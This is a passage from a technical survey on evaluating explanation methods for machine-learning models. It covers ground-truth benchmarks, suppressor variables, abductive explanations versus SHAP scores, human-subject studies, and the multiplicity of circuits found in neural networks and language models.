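The other remedy is to derive the correct explanation from the model itself instead of from the planted rule. In *Evaluating local explanation methods on ground truth*, Guidotti (2021) uses a program to generate transparent classifiers rather than training them. Each classifier is itself the known rule, so the reason behind each decision is available by design and the model cannot diverge from the rule.

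The drawback of using the known rule itself as the classifier is that nothing has been learned. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues note that such a classifier can test only methods that look at inputs and outputs, not those that need the inside of a trained network. The teex software package, documented in *Generating data with available g.t. feature importance explanations*, uses Guidotti's generator to produce data sets with labels and true explanations. A new model trained on those labels may not follow the generator, so anyone who trains one has to check this again.

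In their 2026 benchmark, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues keep the training step and measure importance on the trained model. Their tabular test has three features, each with 101 levels from 0 to 1, and the class is 1 when

$$0.5\,\sin\!\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_1\right) + 0.25\,\sin\!\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_2\right) + 0.125\,\sin\!\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_3\right) > 0.6.$$

They trained a neural network on about four million examples, nearly four times the number of distinct inputs, and it learned the rule almost perfectly. To get the true importance of a feature, they lower it by one level and record how much the network's output changes:

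$$g_j = f(\mathbf{x}) - f(\mathbf{x} \text{ with } x_j \text{ one level lower}).$$

Agreement is the overlap between the true scores and the method's scores, where 1 is perfect. The gradient, the rate at which the output changes as a feature changes, scored 0.98. LORE, which builds a small decision tree around the instance, scored 0.78. Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, Kernel SHAP (a version of SHAP that works with any model) and LIME scored between 0.56 and 0.64.

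The gradient was almost certain to score well because the benchmark's ground truth is nearly proportional to it. The benchmark uses the change in output when a feature moves by one level. One level is a step of 0.01, so the change is roughly the gradient times 0.01. Kernel SHAP's low score of 0.60 comes mostly from defining importance differently from the benchmark. Sampling explains little of the gap, because three features have only eight subsets and the program drew 25 samples.

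A definition of importance based on guarantees would give a different answer. At the input where all three features equal 1, the rule's abductive explanations (AXps) are {1,2} and {1,3}, so feature 1 is necessary and the other two are interchangeable. Lowering any one feature by a single level does not change the class, and the "true" importance consists of tiny changes in the network's confidence. Taking the reference answer from the model ensures that the answer and the explanation are both about the model, but it also requires choosing a definition of importance, which reopens the dispute between relevance and SHAP scores.

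### Features that help the model but say nothing about the class

Some researchers reject both sides of that dispute. Their main example is the suppressor variable, a feature that is unrelated to the class on its own but improves predictions by removing noise from another feature. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) describes a medical case in which sex is the suppressor. A disease raises the level of a blood marker, but the marker's normal level also differs between the sexes, while the disease is equally common in both.

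A discrete version fits in a four-row table. Let $d$ be 1 for one sex and 0 for the other, let $y$ be 1 for people with the disease and 0 for people without it, and suppose that all four combinations are equally common. The features are the marker, $x_1 = y + d$, and the sex, $x_2 = d$. The model computes $x_1 - x_2$, which always equals $y$.

| Marker $x_1$ | Sex $x_2$ | Disease | AXp | Exact SHAP scores of marker, sex |
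|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no | {1} | −1/2, 0 |
| 1 | 0 | yes | {1,2} | 1/4, 1/4 |
| 1 | 1 | no | {1,2} | −1/4, −1/4 |
| 2 | 1 | yes | {1} | 1/2, 0 |

Sex alone is useless for diagnosis, since half of each sex has the disease. The marker alone gives the right diagnosis at most three times out of four, because a reading of 1 is ambiguous. Sex and the marker together always give the right diagnosis. For the two people with a reading of 1, sex is relevant and its SHAP score equals the marker's, so the two notions of importance are consistent here.

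Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that both answers are unfit for most of the purposes people have in mind. They want explanation methods to satisfy the statistical association property, which requires any feature marked as important to be statistically related to the class. A doctor who learns that sex was as important as the marker may well conclude, wrongly, that one sex is more prone to the disease. A hiring model with a high score for gender might be using gender to discriminate or to cancel a bias in some other measurement, and the score does not show which. The same applies to models that people consider readable without any explanation method, since a tree for the four rows has to test sex whenever the marker is 1.

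The opposing view is that the model does use the feature. If someone had entered the wrong sex for the patient in the second row, the diagnosis would have flipped, and an explanation that left sex out would hide this. Haufe and colleagues reply that a model like this one is unaffected by changes in the suppressor. They mean a change in $d$ itself, which would also move the marker and leave $x_1 - x_2$ the same, while the opposing view concerns a change to the table entry alone, which would change the prediction. Someone looking for data-entry errors or ways to manipulate the model needs to know the effect of changing the entry, and a medical researcher needs to know the effect of changing $d$.

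A developer might also suspect that a suppressor is a shortcut and delete it, which here would lower accuracy from 100 to 75 per cent. *Feature salience* (2026) points out that a model which subtracts a suppressor is not necessarily less accurate on data without one. If $d$ were always 0, the marker would equal the disease and the model would still be right.

Applied strictly to single features, the association property would forbid a method to call any of the features that determine the class in parity5+5 important. The class in this data set depends only on whether an odd number of five features equal 1, and each of the five is unrelated to the class when taken alone. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) avoids this problem by also accepting features that are tied to the class "by construction". That works in a benchmark, where the constructor knows the rule, but doesn't help with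 real data.

### What the suppressor tests found

In the 2021 benchmark, Wilming and colleagues used 8 × 8 pixel images. The class affects two patches on the left side, and a distractor unrelated to the class affects the upper left and upper right corners. The upper right corner is therefore a suppressor, because a model can use it to remove the distractor from the upper left. They generated 100 data sets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths and trained logistic regression models, which classified images nearly perfectly at the highest strength.

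The true features are the pixels with a class signal. The main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen true pixel gets a higher score than a randomly chosen other pixel, so guessing gives 0.5. LIME and two methods that shuffle a feature's values levelled off near 0.6, even when the models were almost always right. SHAP did moderately well and Anchors did poorly. Four methods came close to a perfect score at the highest signal strength, including the "linear activation pattern", the covariance between each pixel and the model's output.

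This success calls for the same caution as the gradient's, because in these data a pixel has a class signal exactly when it is correlated with the class, and a nearly perfect model's output follows the class. A method that reports covariance with the output therefore computes nearly the same thing that defines the correct answer. The failures are more informative because they show that the usual tools do not measure association.

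Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, replaced the experiment with formulas for two numerical features. Feature 1 is the class signal plus noise, and feature 2 is noise correlated with it. If $c$ is the correlation and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the sizes of the two noise terms, the weights of the best possible linear model satisfy

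$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\,c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}.$$

With $c = 0.8$ and $s_1$ three times $s_2$, the suppressor has 2.4 times the weight of the only informative feature. Gradients and LIME reproduce these weights, and the usual form of SHAP multiplies each weight by the feature's value. Keeping only the top-ranked features would therefore not remove the suppressor. The methods that give the suppressor a score of exactly zero all use the correlations in the data as well as the model.

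XAI-TRIS tests explanation methods on problems that a linear model cannot solve. Clark and colleagues drew T-shaped and L-shaped blocks on noisy backgrounds of 64 × 64 pixels, with 40,000 images per data set, and compared 16 explanation methods on three kinds of model. Smoothing the noise correlated neighbouring pixels, which creates suppressors, and made the explanations worse in most cases. When the shapes could move and rotate on a smoothed background, a simple edge detector that does not use the model beat nearly all the methods. PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which had excelled in the earlier linear benchmark, lost much of their advantage on most of the harder problems.

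Clark and colleagues accept that a model may use only some of the true pixels, and one of their measures does not penalise omissions. They also report that models with similar accuracy got very different explanations. They rightly treat this as a risk for users, but it need not be an error, because two networks can solve the same task from different pixels, as trees A and B did.

### Scoring explanations without a rule

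Most real data sets have no known rule, so researchers often test explanations by deletion. They replace the features that an explanation ranks highly with neutral values and measure how much the model's output or accuracy changes. They take a large change as a sign that the explanation is faithful to the model.

Deletion and the association property can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. In the marker example, replacing sex with 0 lowers the accuracy from 100 to 75 per cent. An explanation that credits only the marker passes the association test but doesn't account for this drop, while one that also credits sex accounts for the drop but fails the test. The same conflict follows from the formulas of Wilming and colleagues for their two-feature case, where removing the suppressor increases the error unless the correlation is zero.

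Copied features also cause problems. Suppose a third tree outputs 1 when $x_2 = 1$ and at least one of $x_1$ and its copy $x_3$ equals 1. At (1,1,1), deleting either copy alone doesn't change the output, so a test that removes one feature at a time would score both as unimportant. Deleting both does change the output, as the list of CXps, {2} and {1,3}, shows.

*Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) compares several such measures on 32 real data sets. The researchers explained logistic regression, random forests and boosted trees with LIME, Kernel SHAP and Feature Ablation, which replaces one feature at a time with its average and measures the change in output. The table gives mean values for models with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) between 65 and 70 per cent, on instances that all the models classified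 correctly.

| Measure | Better if | LIME | Kernel SHAP | Feature Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness estimate: do the scores match the changes in output when features are replaced? | higher | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.85 |
| Selectivity: how much output is left as the top features are removed in turn? | lower | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Average sensitivity: how much do the scores change when the input changes slightly? | lower | 0.20 | 1.07 | 0.23 |

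Kernel SHAP scores clearly better than LIME on the first measure and clearly worse on the third, while all three methods score about the same on the second. Feature Ablation scores best on the first by a wide margin, which Pereira and colleagues attribute to the method and the measure using similar replacements. The gradient had the same advantage earlier, in a test with a planted rule, which this one lacks. The third measure does not test correctness, since a method that returned the same scores for every input would be perfectly stable.

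Even when the true importances are known, the ranking of explanation methods can depend on the measure used. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues also tested black-and-white silhouettes of birds, where the true importance of a part such as a wing is the change in the model's output when the part is removed. With the same model, images and true scores, Kernel SHAP was slightly better than LIME by the overlap measure (0.34 against 0.29), but LIME was better than Kernel SHAP by a version of AUROC (0.93 against 0.85).

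## Studies with people who use the explanations

The critics of SHAP scores expect that scores which conflict with feature relevance will harm the people who read them. In early 2023, Huang and Marques-Silva wrote that the scores "should be expected to mislead decision makers". A few months later, they wrote that misleading information "will cause human decision makers to consider features that are absolutely irrelevant". By September, they claimed only that it "can" lead people into error.

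None of these papers studied human participants. The exhaustive counts and the audits of software tools compare one calculation with another, so they can't show what a person would conclude from either. A score misleads someone only if they take it to mean something false, and it does harm only if they then judge the model less accurately than they would have without it.

Experimenters usually test understanding by asking people to predict the model's output for a given input (forward simulation) or to work out how a change to the input would affect the output (counterfactual simulation). Many also record how long people take and how they rate the explanation. An explanation can improve one of these results without improving the others.

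### Tables, trees and rules

Some experiments gave people a complete model to read. In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, Huysmans and colleagues (2011) gave inexperienced users credit-scoring problems to solve using decision tables, decision trees, ordinary if-then rules and "oblique" rules, whose conditions combine several features in one formula. People were significantly more accurate, faster and more confident with the tables, and voted them the easiest to use. A table and a tree for the same function have the same AXps and SHAP scores, so a formal comparison of explanations cannot detect this kind of difference.

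Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, varied the rules themselves. They hand-wrote sets of rules about which foods an alien likes or which medicines it needs, so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. Participants had to predict a recommendation, check a given one against the rules, or decide whether changing one fact about the alien would change the answer. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people online and analysed data from 367, excluding most of the rest for failing the practice questions.

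Each extra line of rules added about a second to the time people took to answer correctly, though this effect was significant in only one of the two settings. Each newly defined concept added about six seconds. None of the changes to the rules had a significant effect on accuracy. The kind of question had a larger effect. People took 9 to 21 seconds longer to answer a question about a change than to make a simple prediction, and they made more mistakes. The design may have hidden some effects on accuracy, because people who struggled with the practice questions were excluded and the rest were told to put accuracy before speed. Participants rated the quicker tasks as easier, but they also earned more per hour on those tasks.

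These results give some support to dropping redundant features from an explanation, at least to make it quicker to use. However, Fürnkranz and Kliegr (2018), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, collected about 3,000 judgments from online workers and argue that longer rules can be more convincing than shorter ones. An AXp could therefore be quicker to use than the full path through a tree but seem less plausible.

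People who use a model faster don't always make more accurate predictions with it. *Multi-Value Rule Sets* (2017) describes a survey in which 70 students made predictions with small rule models for credit card data. They were least accurate with the models from one learning method, but they used those models faster than the ones from two other methods.

### Learning to feed aliens

Three studies of counterfactual explanations used a game with a known rule. Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo*, asked players to feed a pack of aliens up to six leaves from each of five plants, which allows 16,807 meals. A decision tree trained on all of these meals determined how much the pack grew or shrank. In the simpler version, the pack grew faster with more leaves of plant 2, up to five, but only if the meal had one or two leaves of plant 4. The harder version also required at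 least four leaves of plant 5.

Players chose twelve meals and saw a summary after every second one. For each meal, half of them also saw a counterfactual, a similar meal that would have given a better result. Unlike a CXp, a counterfactual gives the new values of the features to change.

A second study, *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022), compared the closest counterfactuals, which change the meal as little as possible, with "plausible" ones taken from the training data. A third, *For Better or Worse* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2023), compared players who were told what would have been better, what would have been worse, both, or neither.

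| Comparison | Players recruited | Players analysed | Size of the pack | Decision time | Telling relevant plants from irrelevant ones | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuals or none, harder rule | 45 | 39 | larger with counterfactuals | no difference | better with counterfactuals | higher with counterfactuals |
| Counterfactuals or none, simpler rule | 45 | 43 | larger with counterfactuals | no difference | no difference | higher with counterfactuals |
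| Closest or plausible | 100 | 74 | larger with closest | no difference | no difference | no difference |
| Better, worse, both or neither | 161 | 158 | largest with better | not reported | better meals beat worse meals | no difference |

Counterfactuals greatly improved performance. Under the harder rule, no player without them finished with more than two aliens, the minimum. But performance in this game measures understanding imperfectly, because a counterfactual gives the player a better meal to copy. Under the simpler rule, players with counterfactuals fed their aliens much better but were no better overall at identifying the relevant plants. The test of their knowledge may have been too coarse, since all the players with counterfactuals named plant 2 as relevant, compared with only 57 per cent of those without.

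The players' ratings were a poor guide to which counterfactuals worked. In the second study, Kuhl and colleagues had expected the plausible counterfactuals to help more, but the closest ones worked better, and the ratings did not reflect this. In the third study, players who learned only which meals would have been worse did no better than players with no explanation, though they rated their feedback about as highly. Descriptions of worse meals were as true of the tree as descriptions of better ones, so a correct explanation can fail to help with the task.

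These experiments provide no evidence about misleading explanations, because Kuhl and colleagues tried to prevent them. In the first study they limited the depth of the tree, since a deeper tree might have learned accidental patterns and produced counterfactuals that changed irrelevant plants.

### A decision tree for heart disease

*Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) reports a study that used a decision tree so that the explanations could be compared with the model. The tree predicts heart disease from 13 features and has at most four levels of tests. The paper describes the tree as a "clear ground truth" for assessing the plausibility of explanations "informally", but defines no measure of agreement for this check and reports no result from it.

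Barbu and colleagues ran an experiment comparing a chat assistant with a dashboard. Both provided the same SHAP scores and counterfactuals, and both let users try out changes to a patient's data. Ten people took part, but the researchers excluded five whose answers showed signs of AI assistance or other misconduct. The remaining five all had healthcare backgrounds.

With either interface, all five participants correctly reported the prediction for a patient and the effect of changing one feature. Their answers differed between the interfaces when they had to name the feature that contributed most to a patient's prediction. With the chat assistant, four people named resting blood pressure, which had the highest SHAP score for that patient. With the dashboard and a different patient, all five named the feature with the highest score across all patients. At the median, participants rated the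 chat assistant two points higher than the dashboard on a five-point scale for ease of use, clarity and their own understanding, but no higher for trust.

Barbu and colleagues treat the feature with the top SHAP score as the right answer. They don't report whether blood pressure was relevant to that patient's prediction, although a tree of this depth has at most 16 leaves and a program could list the CXps immediately. If blood pressure was irrelevant, the critics would say that the four people who gave the "right" answer were misled.

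### What people do with importance scores

In *CoAX*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 20 students to think aloud while predicting the outputs of models with five features. The students who saw signed scores, which show whether each feature counts for or against a class, all compared the total for one class with the total for the other, often using only the longest bars or counting the bars on each side. Of the students who saw importance scores without a direction, some picked out the features with the largest scores and recalled earlier cases with similar values, and some looked for patterns in the scores and ignored the feature values, a strategy that Rawshan and colleagues call flawed.

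An irrelevant feature with a high score would affect these readers differently. In the hand-built tree with four features, the irrelevant feature 1 has the largest score at (0,0,0,0), but the other three scores are negative and together outweigh it, so someone who adds up the scores correctly predicts 0. Someone who looks only at the size of the scores might instead recall other cases with $x_1 = 0$, and only five of those eight inputs have output 0. The effect also depends on how the scores are displayed. The undirected version in *CoAX* keeps only the scores that support the prediction, so it would give feature 1 no importance.

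*Rules or Weights?* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) reports a larger experiment in which 340 people received the weights of a linear formula, the rules of a small decision tree, or both. The formula and the tree each imitated the same neural network, which had six features. Weights helped most with predictions about wine quality, and rules helped most with mushrooms, where the pattern was less linear. People with rules predicted much less accurately when they had to remember the rules than when they could see them, but people with weights didn't have this problem. Counterfactual questions were again harder than forward prediction.

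This is similar to comparing AXps with SHAP scores, but the explanations described the whole network approximately, whereas AXps and SHAP scores describe one prediction at a time. The dependence on the data is still a reason to test more than one classifier. Rawshan and colleagues also review earlier comparisons with conflicting results, some favouring the rules from Anchors and others the weights from LIME.

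*Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023) compared SHAP with LIME by having 46 people read plots for a neural network. In a trial run, participants tended to interpret the plots using their own ideas about features such as the crime rate. A wrong answer in such a study may therefore come from what the feature's name suggests to the participant rather than from its score.

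The best evidence that a bad explanation can do harm comes from *Sparks of Explainability* (2025). It reports that, in experiments with 1,150 participants, people were worse at predicting an image classifier's output when given uninformative explanations than when given none. Exact SHAP scores may not cause the same harm, because they contain information about the model even when they conflict with relevance. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) tested explanations of text classifiers with 173 people. None of the explanations helped participants predict the output, but some helped them edit the text to make the model less confident.

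### An experiment that would test the claim

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that compares how well people predict the outputs of the same small classifier when given AXps or SHAP scores. Such an experiment could use functions of four yes/no features. Neutral feature names, as in the alien plants example, would prevent participants from relying on prior knowledge.

One group would study a set of instances with their SHAP scores, a second would study the same instances with their AXps, and a third would see only the inputs and outputs. A fourth group would get SHAP scores shuffled among the features, to check whether any explanation at all makes people pay more attention. Everyone would then predict the outputs for new inputs without seeing explanations. With signed SHAP scores, people could work out the output without having learned anything about the classifier, because the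 scores add up to the output minus the average output. Some of the new inputs should match none of the AXps the second group studied, since an AXp gives the answer for any input that matches it.

Each participant would learn one function from instances where relevance and the SHAP scores agree, and another from instances where an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one. If the critics are right, people given SHAP scores will do worse than people given no explanation on the second function but not on the first. If they did worse than the AXp group by the same amount on both functions, the cause might be that rules are easier to use than numbers. For the third Alien Zoo study, Kuhl and colleagues calculated that 40 people per group would be enough to detect a medium-sized effect. Detecting a difference between two such effects would probably take more people.

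The experiment could also ask participants about single instances, such as which one feature to change at (0,0,0,0) in the four-feature tree to make the output 1. Changing any feature except feature 1 works, so someone who guesses will be wrong a quarter of the time. People who see the scores should choose feature 1 more often than that if the scores mislead them, and less often if they understand the signs, as a defender of the scores might hope.

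This question favours AXps because it is close to the definition of relevance. A fair experiment would also include a question that suits SHAP scores, such as whether learning only that $x_1 = 0$ makes an output of 1 more likely. Learning this does make that output more likely, but the AXp does not show it.

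## What the small tests show about neural networks and language models

A neural network computes its output through layers of simple units joined by adjustable weights. Large networks have billions of weights, and nobody can write out their lookup tables. How far a finding about an eight-row table applies to such a model depends on the kind of finding.

### What a small case can prove

One counterexample refutes a claim about all classifiers, however large the next model is. The hand-built tree with four features, for example, refutes the claim that an irrelevant feature never outranks a relevant one. A defender might reply that the claim was only ever about neural networks, but a small network computes the same function. Write $r(z)$ for the larger of $z$ and 0, an operation that many networks apply in their hidden units, and let

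$$t = x_2 + x_3 + x_4 - 3x_1, \qquad \text{output} = r(t) - 2r(t-1) + r(t-2).$$

If $x_1 = 1$, then $t$ is at most 0 and so is every term. If $x_1 = 0$, then $t$ counts the ones among the other features, and the output is 1 only when $t = 1$. This network has three hidden units and agrees with the tree on all sixteen inputs. AXps and exact SHAP scores depend only on the outputs, so for the network too, feature 1 is irrelevant at (0,0,0,0) but has the largest score. A network with one hidden unit per row can reproduce any table of yes/no features, so every such counterexample also applies to neural networks.

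Success on small cases proves much less. In most functions of four yes/no features with yes/no outputs, the exhaustive count found inputs where the scores rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one. This never happens in the sixteen functions of two such features, so a test limited to those sixteen would miss the problem.

Frequencies are also hard to extrapolate from these small tests to language models. Language models resemble neither the functions in the exhaustive count nor the small trained trees, so their rate has to be measured directly.

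### Counterexamples without discrete values

Most neural networks take continuous inputs and return continuous outputs such as probabilities, whereas the output of a discrete table jumps from one row to the next. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* tests whether the conflict between relevance and SHAP scores is a side effect of using discrete tables, using regression models with two continuous features.

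One test model has two features, each ranging from −1/2 to 3/2. It returns $x_1$ when $x_1$ is at least 1/2. Otherwise it returns $x_2 - 2$ if $x_2$ is below 1/2 and $x_2 + 1$ if not. At (1,1), the relevant feature, $x_1$, scores 0, and the irrelevant one, $x_2$, scores 1/2. The model's outputs cover whole ranges of numbers, but they still jump where $x_1$ crosses 1/2.

The next example has no jumps. It is Lipschitz-continuous, which means the outputs for two inputs never differ by more than a fixed multiple of the distance between those inputs. Researchers train networks to have this property because it limits how much a small change to the input can alter the output.

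The features lie between 0 and 2, and the instance is again (1,1). The published formula has four pieces and an adjustable constant. With the constant set to 1/4, it simplifies to

$$\rho(x_1, x_2) = 1 + (x_1 - 1)\,s,$$

where the slope $s$ depends on the quarter of the square that contains the input:

| | $x_2 \le 1$ | $x_2 \ge 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1 \le 1$ | $s = 1$ | $s = 7x_2 - 6$ |
| $x_1 \ge 1$ | $s = 2$ | $s = 3 - x_2$ |

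The slope is never below 1, so the output equals 1 exactly when $x_1 = 1$. The other feature only affects how much the output changes when $x_1$ changes.

Any small tolerance for treating two outputs as the same works here. Fixing $x_1 = 1$ guarantees output 1, while fixing only $x_2 = 1$ lets the output range from 0 to 3. Therefore {1} is the only AXp and the only CXp, and feature 2 is irrelevant.

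The scores need four averages over a uniform distribution. In each quarter, $x_1 - 1$ averages −1/2 or +1/2, and one multiplies this by the average slope. The average outputs are 1/2 and −5/4 in the quarters with $x_1 \le 1$, and 2 and 7/4 in the quarters with $x_1 \ge 1$. The overall average is 3/4. With $x_2$ fixed at 1, the average is halfway between 1/2 and 2, or 5/4. Whenever $x_1$ is fixed at 1, the average is 1. Hence

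$$\mathrm{Sv}(1) = \tfrac12\left(1 - \tfrac34\right) + \tfrac12\left(1 - \tfrac54\right) = 0, \qquad \mathrm{Sv}(2) = \tfrac12\left(\tfrac54 - \tfrac34\right) + \tfrac12(1 - 1) = \tfrac14.$$

The feature that determines the output scores 0 and the irrelevant one scores 1/4. The two contributions of feature 1 cancel, as they did in the two-feature table.

This function still has kinks where the pieces meet. The paper sketches a way to replace them with polynomials that can be differentiated any chosen number of times. One polynomial is enough, however:

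$$\rho(x_1, x_2) = 1 + (x_1 - 1)^2\left[1 - 6(x_2 - 1)^2\right].$$

On the same square, $(x_1-1)^2$ and $(x_2-1)^2$ both average 1/3. The average output is 2/3 when neither input is fixed and 4/3 when $x_2 = 1$, so the scores are 0 and 1/3. This function is smooth everywhere.

Discreteness therefore does not cause the conflict. A network trained to imitate either function closely would have nearly the same scores, because its averages could differ from the function's by no more than the network's largest error. But these functions were designed to produce the conflict, so they are not evidence that ordinary training often produces functions like them.

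### Many mechanisms for one truth table

AXps and SHAP scores explain a network in terms of its inputs and outputs. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to identify which parts of a network produce its output and what algorithm they carry out. A truth table determines the AXps of every instance, but not how the network computes its output.

A network with two hidden units shows how one mechanism can have several descriptions. It computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1:

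$$h_1 = r(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = r(3 - 2x_1 - 2x_2), \qquad \text{output} = 6 - 3h_1 - 2h_2.$$

| Ones in the input | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Each unit can be read as a yes/no signal by choosing a threshold above which it counts as on. If both thresholds are between 0 and 1, $h_1$ detects "at least one", $h_2$ detects "not both", and the output is 1 when both signals are on. If both thresholds are higher, $h_1$ detects "both", $h_2$ detects "neither", and the output is 1 when both signals are off. Both readings fit every number in the table, but $h_1$ detects something different in each.

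Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted such alternatives in trained networks small enough for a complete search. The networks learned logic gates with two inputs, such as AND, OR and XOR. The researchers searched in two directions, each with a strict criterion at every step:

- Starting from the network, they listed its circuits, which are subnetworks that connect the inputs to the output. A circuit counted only if it gave the right output on every test input with the rest of the network removed. For each such circuit, they listed every way to read its units as logic gates that fitted the units' activations.
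- Starting from an algorithm, they took a logical formula for the function and looked for units that could hold its intermediate values. To test a match, they copied those units' activations from a run on one input into a run on another. The output had to change as the formula predicted for every pair of inputs.

One network with two hidden layers of three units computed XOR perfectly. It contained 85 perfect circuits with an average of about 536 interpretations each, for a total of 45,543 explanations. Méloux and colleagues also started from formulas and searched the network for matches. They tried only two formulas and found 159 perfect matches, some for each.

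They then trained many networks with two to five units in each hidden layer. As layer size increased, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that started from formulas. No network had exactly one circuit with exactly one reading, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one match to a formula. The circuit counts are, if anything, too low, because the search skipped circuits that used most of the network. Networks that learned several gates at once had fewer explanations, though the trend levelled off at four gates.

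How bad this is depends on how different the explanations are. Two readings like those of $h_1$ do not seriously conflict, since both follow from the fuller statement that $h_1$ counts the ones. Part of the huge total probably comes from treating units with three or four levels as if they had two. But that cannot explain the 85 circuits, because they use different parts of the network.

### Whether to expect a single explanation

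Méloux and colleagues leave open whether it matters that an explanation is unique. Someone who wants to predict or control a network can use any explanation that lets them do so, and physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying entities. In the experiments, choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate. The researchers note that their networks are toys, but say that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger models should show why.

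Three studies from 2026 looked for the problem in language models, the large networks that produce text by predicting what comes next.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave five models a copying task in which a sequence appears twice and the model has to continue the second copy. They varied only how common the words (strictly, word fragments) were. They used ACDC, an automatic method that removes connections with little effect on the output, to find 75 circuits. The circuits for rare and common words had different connections, but each also worked on the other kind of word. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the circuits were enough to achieve at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance.

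A test that finds no difference may be too weak to detect one. Makou and colleagues therefore trained small models on a task with two known rules. Depending on a cue, the model had to copy from the prompt or recall a memorised answer. Six of these models used different parts for the two rules, and the tests detected this. This check of the researchers' method makes their negative result much more convincing. On this evidence, many circuits can be partial views of the same computation.

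Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, disputes that this holds in general. The study covered one model, GPT-2 small, on one task, choosing the right name to complete a sentence. It varied seven settings of the analysis, using only values from published software. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4 per cent of their connections, and the circuits' behaviour agreed hardly more than chance would predict. The most common conclusion was that the mechanism was in the early layers, and the next most common was that it was in the late layers. Even among circuits of equal size, 27 per cent of pairs implied different locations for the mechanism.

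The two results are compatible, because Makou and colleagues kept their method fixed and changed the words, while Mahale changed the method. Some of Mahale's circuits are also poor. About a third have only ten of the model's 32,491 connections, whereas Méloux and colleagues counted only circuits that reproduced their network perfectly. Some of the disagreement may therefore be between better and worse circuits, but an auditor has no known answer to use to tell them apart.

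Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, built what amounts to a lookup table inside a language model. Yavuz used questions that take two steps to answer, such as going from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and then to the answer, Scar. For each question, Yavuz picked 12 neurons and allowed each two values, its usual activation or its activation on the simpler question about the first step. This gave 12 yes/no features, and Yavuz ran the model on all 4,096 combinations.

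Across three models, replacing all 12 activations made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases. The smallest sets of neurons that do this are exactly the CXps of the table. In 17 of the 28 cases, two CXps had no neuron in common. Every AXp must share a neuron with both, so in those cases no single neuron, held at its usual value, could have guaranteed the original answer. Showing that one group of neurons changes the answer does not show that it is the only such group, or that all its neurons are needed. In the *Lion King* example, four of the 12 neurons were enough to change the answer in one model, and seven and eight were enough in the other two.

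### Networks built to follow a known program

Researchers can avoid arguing about which circuit is right by building a network that implements a chosen one. Tracr is a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The program determines the circuit, so researchers already know what it is.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, object that these compiled networks look nothing like trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, and they use only a small part of their activations for the task. A method that works on them might be exploiting the empty space. Gupta and colleagues instead train ordinary-looking transformers to imitate the compiled ones from the inside:

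1. They assign each step of the program to a part of the new network.
2. During training, they copy activations from one input's run into another's, in the program and the network together, and penalise the network when its output differs from the program's.
3. They do the same to parts with no assigned step, and penalise any change in the output.

An earlier training method left out the third step, and parts outside the intended circuit still influenced the output. With the third step, that influence was small. The collection has 86 such networks, and their weights are distributed much like those of normally trained networks.

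The team tested five circuit-finding methods on 16 of the networks. They scored each method by AUROC, which here is the chance that a connection in the true circuit ranks above one outside it. ACDC did clearly better than subnetwork probing, which learns which parts of a network it can switch off. Earlier comparisons had not shown a clear difference between the two, and had relied mainly on circuits that people worked out by hand. Edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of removing a connection, did poorly. A refined version that averages gradients over several steps was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC.

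A method that fails on these small networks may still give faithful results on the largest language models, although Gupta and colleagues present the benchmark as a minimum standard that rules this out. They found that the gradients in these networks were unusually small, possibly because training had continued until the imitation was perfect, and this may have hurt the methods that rely on gradients. If so, those methods need not fail in the same way on networks without this oddity. As with the small tables, a failure refutes the claim that a method always works, but it does not predict how the method will do elsewhere.

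The known answer is also a little less certain than it looks. Only parts inside the intended circuit affected the output when the researchers replaced activations with their averages, but parts outside it also had an effect when they set activations to zero.

### Language models trained on known rules

A language model can also describe its own reasons in words, but nobody knows the correct description for an ordinary model. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore uses a substitute, counting an explanation as "right" if it names the word found to influence the prediction. Training a model on a stated rule provides a better standard for judging its explanations.

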